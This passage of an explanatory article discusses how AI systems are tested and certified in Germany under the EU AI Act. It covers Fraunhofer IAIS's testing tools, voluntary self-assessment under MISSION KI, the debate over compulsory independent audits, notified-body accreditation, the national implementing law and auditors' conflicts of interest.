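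The catalog relies mainly on documents, and an assessor needs software to check the numbers in them. The project ZERTIFIZIERTE KI ("certified AI"), led by Fraunhofer IAIS, aimed in part to develop such software. Its partners were the universities of Bonn and Cologne, RWTH Aachen University, DIN and the Federal Office for Information Security. The project held its closing event on 7 December 2026.

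In the 2023 white paper *KI-Anwendungen systematisch prüfen und absichern*, Poretschkin and three colleagues propose three levels of assurance that show how documents and tools fit together. At level 1, an assessor examines documentation, for example with the catalog. Level 2 adds technical tests by qualified testers. Level 3 adds a formal argument that the developers have dealt with every AI risk, a method still under research at the time. A company could choose the level according to how much harm its system might do, which would keep costs down for less critical systems.

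In the bank example, a level 1 assessor would read that the gap is four points, while a level 2 tester would run the scorer and recalculate the gap. The Graz study suggests that this testing is worth the expense, since only technical testing revealed the first model's low confidence.

The project's test platform is a website that offers tools from the institute and from other providers. A company that does not want to upload its model or data can run the platform on its own computers. The platform's underlying software framework stores each version of a model, dataset and test procedure so that another tester can repeat the test under the same conditions.

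One of the tools, AIBench, compares models. If one model gets 91% right and another 90%, the difference may come from chance, such as the random numbers used at the start of training. AIBench therefore combines several runs and applies statistical tests to the results. This helps a developer choose between models, but an assessor cannot use it to decide whether 91% is enough.

ScrutinAI helps experts find where a model fails, mainly with images. An expert explores the model's errors, forms a hypothesis about what they have in common, and examines the images that fit it. With the emotion software, an expert might suspect from a few errors that the model does badly on older faces, and then check all the older faces in the data. This only works if the expert suspects the right thing and the data record the relevant attribute, in this case age.

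The white paper also presents tools for estimating a model's uncertainty and for fuzzing, or feeding a system many altered inputs to provoke errors. As of December 2026, Fraunhofer IAIS still describes the project's tools as prototypes, though it has tested them with companies from several industries. Project manager Fabian Malms says the project has shown that companies can demonstrate trustworthiness on real systems and not only on paper. Strong evidence for this would include data on how many known faults the tools detect and whether two testers using them on the same system reach the same verdict.

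### Systems that plan and act on their own

In the same press release, Poretschkin says the project has laid the foundations for testing AI systems and developing them in line with the Act. But he adds that AI systems now plan and act on their own, which poses new challenges for testers and quality managers.

Both of the difficulties in his earlier blog post become worse with such systems, though he does not spell these challenges out in the quotation. A credit scorer produces one number for each applicant, and a tester can compare it with what the applicant later did. An AI agent that handles the whole application might look up accounts, write to the applicant and ask for documents. If it can choose among ten actions at each of ten steps, there are ten billion possible sequences, and a harmless early action may lead to a harmful one later. Its behaviour can also change when one of the programs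 it uses changes, even if the bank does not change the model.

An assessor can still use some existing methods on an agent, such as describing it in a profile, asking how much it may do without a person's approval, and keeping a record of its actions. It is less clear what a representative test set would be for a system that partly determines which situations it encounters. Poretschkin calls the project's results an excellent starting point for developing ways to test these systems.

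## Who should test, and whether auditors are ready

Poretschkin thinks someone other than the developer should evaluate an AI system. In his blog post for the Lamarr Institute, he argues that people will accept AI in sensitive areas only if they can trust that it works correctly and that its developers met high quality standards. He adds that impartial evaluation has proven a reliable way to build trust, and that a report, seal or certificate makes the result visible to outsiders. The Act relies on such evaluation much less than readers might expect from his argument, since it lets a bank assess its own credit-scoring system.

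### Does independent evaluation build trust?

The claim about acceptance fits some uses of AI better than others. A driver who distrusts an assistance system can often switch it off, but a loan applicant usually has no say in how the bank scores applications and may not know that it uses AI. The bank can therefore use AI without the applicant's trust.

Poretschkin and eleven co-authors came close to this point in *Welche Zertifizierung ist hilfreich für Verbraucher\*innen?* (Baeva, Brunner and colleagues, 2023), a white paper on voluntary certificates. They ask whether consumers can refuse AI without disadvantage, and cite surveys in which people strongly favour outside checks of AI. One survey comes from the TÜV association, whose members sell such checks.

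Poretschkin's post gives no example of impartial evaluation building trust, but the white paper mentions lifts, cars and baby food. A lift inspector, however, can draw on long experience of which parts fail and how often. Weindauer and von Janowski (2024) work for TÜV AI.Lab, which specialises in testing AI. In their talk *Prüfung und Zertifizierung von KI in der Praxis*, they said that testers could not calculate failure probabilities for AI models, had few statistics to go on, and in many areas had no well-tried methods or metrics. This is somewhat too pessimistic, because a tester can estimate a credit scorer's error rate from past loans. Estimating how often the scorer will fail under conditions that nobody has yet observed is much harder.

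It is also unclear who counts as impartial, because a company usually pays its auditor. Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, note that some experts rule out any financial relationship, while others accept paid audits if the auditor manages conflicts of interest. *AI Gatekeepers* (2026), a paper on organisations that vouch for AI systems, proposes accreditation and independence rules modelled on those for notified bodies. It also proposes a counterpart to the audit committee inside the client company.

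Seals and certificates make a result visible, but they can mislead. Baeva and colleagues cite a study of products labelled as sustainable on large German shopping sites. Only 14% carried a credible label that a third party had checked, and two thirds carried one that the maker or seller had defined. The CE marking could cause similar confusion. If a bank applies it to its credit scorer after internal control, a customer may assume that an outside body tested the model. Baeva and colleagues therefore want certificates to come with information about who tested the system and against which criteria.

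### Should independent audits be compulsory?

Poretschkin does not appear to have said publicly whether the law should require independent audits. His blog post mentions only that the Commission's draft called for an assessment of high-risk AI. The white paper deals with voluntary certificates, but also notes that most high-risk systems will undergo only self-assessment, which does not produce a certificate in the proper sense.

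Baeva and colleagues list low thresholds, selective criteria, inadequate testing and patchy monitoring among the dangers of self-assessment. Suppose a bank decides that approval rates among good borrowers may differ by at most five percentage points between two groups, then measures a gap of seven. It could raise the limit to eight and pass. An outside auditor could at least ask why the bank had raised the limit. Someone could accept this argument and still oppose a legal duty to use outside auditors, for example because there are too few of them.

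#### The Weizenbaum Institute's case for a duty

Berendt and colleagues do want third-party assessment to be a legal duty. In their position paper for the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research institute for digital society, they ask the German government to press the Commission to extend the notified-body procedure, or parts of it, to the seven areas of Annex III that now rely on internal control. Article 43 already gives the Commission this power. Berendt and colleagues also want outside auditors to re-examine systems periodically, as inspectors do with cars, and the results to be recorded in a central register.

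Their main evidence is two cases in which, they write, internal checks neither detected nor disclosed the harm. One is a welfare fraud detection system in Rotterdam that disproportionately targeted people on low incomes, and the other is Workday's software for screening job applicants. The Workday case is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the legal commentary they cite reports only that a US court conditionally certified an age discrimination claim. That lets a group of applicants pursue the claim together but does not decide whether the software discriminated. They write as if the court had certified that the software had a disparate impact.

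Even the Rotterdam case does not show that a notified body would have found the problem. Berendt and colleagues credit journalists and civil society groups with uncovering such harms, and they count both as third parties. The Commission's power would bring in only notified bodies, which work under contract for the provider. The evidence therefore supports giving outsiders access to AI systems at least as much as it supports compulsory certification. Two of the nine authors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing company that could gain business if certification became compulsory.

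#### The case for self-assessment

Self-assessment costs less, and Berendt and colleagues accept that it reduces the administrative burden. It is also faster, which matters because developers change AI systems often. If a bank retrained its model every three months and each new version needed a two-month outside audit, every version would be two months out of date when the bank started using it.

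The legislators also had doubts about the auditors. The Act's recitals limit outside assessment, at least at first, because certifiers' experience is in product safety and AI poses different risks. Before the Commission extends the notified-body procedure, it must consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

The shortage of auditors is a good reason for delay, but a weaker one for keeping internal control permanently. Testing companies have little reason to train auditors for credit-scoring systems while no bank has to hire them. The Commission could start with one area, such as employment, or require a notified body to examine only the technical documentation. Either option would create some demand without sending every provider to an auditor at once.

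### MISSION KI, a voluntary standard for low-risk systems

Poretschkin has publicly supported a voluntary scheme. In November 2023, Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, announced MISSION KI, a federal initiative that planned a voluntary quality seal for AI. In Fraunhofer IAIS's *Neu gegründete Initiative MISSION KI entwickelt Gütesiegel für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), Poretschkin says that trust between people and machines depends on AI systems being demonstrably transparent and reliable, and that the institute will contribute its testing expertise, including its assessment catalog.

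Two years later the partners presented a quality standard and an online testing portal for systems below the Act's high-risk threshold. The standard is mainly for start-ups and smaller companies. *Verifiable AI quality* (2025), an announcement by VDE, the German electrical engineering association and one of the partners, describes a final test report but no seal.

#### How a system passes

A company can carry out the whole assessment itself. According to *MISSION KI*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, the company first describes the system and its purpose, then decides how much protection the application needs in six dimensions: data, non-discrimination, transparency, human oversight, reliability and cybersecurity. Some of these may not apply to a particular system, but every company has to examine reliability.

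Next, the company breaks each dimension into criteria, each criterion into indicators, and each indicator into observables, which are things someone can check. It grades every observable from A to D and combines the grades into a rating for each criterion. To pass, each rating must reach the level that the protection need requires, which is an A when the need is high.

A hypothetical online shop that recommends products based on past purchases would fail if it rated its need for data protection as high and its measures earned a B. The same measures might pass if it rated the need as moderate. The shop rates both the need and the measures itself, and it chooses whether to have an outsider validate the ratings. Technical tests and documents make the grades easier to check, but the shop still has an interest in passing.

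This falls short of the 2023 position of Poretschkin and his co-authors, who wrote that even voluntary certificates should come from independent testers. A company that pays for outside validation would come closer. VDE already sells help with evaluations under the standard, according to its *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

#### What a pass means in law

A pass has little legal effect. The Act requires no conformity assessment for low-risk systems, so the shop does not need one to sell its software. MISSION KI's document is not a harmonised standard, so a pass creates no presumption of conformity. The shop must still meet any transparency duties that apply to it.

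The result covers only the version tested, and lapses if the system's purpose changes or conditions change substantially. Baeva and colleagues give the example of a smartwatch, which is not normally high-risk but could become so if people use it to record medical data for diagnosis. The original watch's MISSION KI pass would then lapse, and the provider would need a conformity assessment.

A pass shows that a company has worked through a structured set of questions and judged its measures adequate, which could help it answer a customer or a public buyer. But the OECD's entry describes the outcome as a plausibility check that does not quantify the remaining risk, and lists no cases of a company using the standard.

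### How a testing company becomes a notified body

In Germany, a company that wants to assess biometric systems under the Act would normally start with DAkkS, the national accreditation body. Accreditation is a formal finding that a testing organisation is competent and impartial. Jacobs, Kuch and two colleagues (2026) explain the process in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. All four work for DAkkS but write in their own names.

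DAkkS examines the company against an international standard for its type of work. For the Act's notified-body procedure, the European association of accreditation bodies recommends EN ISO/IEC 17065, which covers organisations that certify products, processes and services, because the procedure goes beyond an audit of quality management. The recommendation is not binding. After the examination, a national authority decides whether to designate the company and notifies the Commission and the other member states.

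Jacobs and colleagues consider these requirements for assessment bodies well suited to AI, but see the main problem in the procedures the bodies have to follow. Since test results can become outdated, an assessor needs to know how the provider deals with unexpected behaviour, and has to check again later. The notified-body procedure for biometric systems includes such follow-up, while internal control requires only one assessment of the provider's quality management.

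Jacobs and colleagues found that some procedures for regulated products do not examine quality management. A competent body could follow one of these procedures correctly and still miss a model that becomes more biased as it is used. They finished their article before the July 2026 amendments changed how such products are assessed, so this criticism may no longer fully apply.

They also found a gap for custom-made medical devices. EU law does not require outside assessment for most of these devices. Because the Act treats a product as high-risk only if sector law requires that assessment, its high-risk requirements do not apply to AI in the exempt devices. These can include diagnostic or treatment software whose errors could kill a patient.

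The authors' favourable view of the requirements for assessment bodies deserves some caution, because they work for the organisation that checks whether companies meet them. Accreditation also cannot supply missing test criteria. Without harmonised standards on bias and data quality, two accredited auditors could apply different limits to the same model.

### What Germany's implementing law changes

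The Act's rules on notified bodies have applied since August 2025, but Germany's implementing law took effect only on 29 July 2026. The law specifies which authorities are responsible, provides for measures to promote innovation, and sets out fines, according to Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026). The Bundesnetzagentur, which also regulates telecoms and energy networks, became the central supervisor and announced that it was taking up the role immediately (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026).

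Companies now know which authority to approach, and that authority can start enforcing the rules. The EU regulation still decides who has to assess a system, and the law does not train any auditors. When the upper house cleared the law in July, the TÜV association welcomed the single supervisor but called for market surveillance and notification processes to be built up quickly, as Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026) reports. This suggests that notification in Germany was still at an early stage. Jacobs and colleagues do not say how many bodies have been notified under the Act in the EU, but the Commission lists notified bodies in its public database, NANDO.

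A shortage would affect providers of biometric systems first, because those whose systems are not for policing or migration need a notified body until the standards are complete. If no notified body can take them on before December 2027, they cannot lawfully bring a new system to market. A bank with a credit-scoring system does not face this problem.

Poretschkin's statements about readiness concern standards and methods more than the number of auditors. In the blog post, he writes that significant work remains on standards for assessing AI, and cites the German standardization roadmap in support. He leads the roadmap's working group on testing, so it is not a fully independent source. In the 2023 white paper, he and eleven others go further and call for test datasets, validated tools and trained auditors. That paper predates both the final Act and the German law.

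### The institute's commercial interest

Poretschkin's department sells the kind of work he recommends. He is the contact named in Fraunhofer IAIS's *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments*, which describes a project to detect and reduce bias in an international technology corporation's training data. The wider Fraunhofer society, with 76 institutes and research facilities, reported in 2023 that contract research made up €2.6 billion of its annual research volume of about €3 billion. These figures don't show how much AI assessment earns.

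Compulsory audits could bring the institute more assessment work, but companies that assess themselves also buy advice and tools, so its interest does not clearly lie in making audits compulsory.

His institute sells evaluations, and that interest matters more for his claim that impartial evaluation reliably builds trust, because he offers no evidence for it. The Act forbids notified bodies to do consultancy that could compromise their independence, so an institute that helps a bank reduce bias in its model would be a poor choice to certify that model afterwards.
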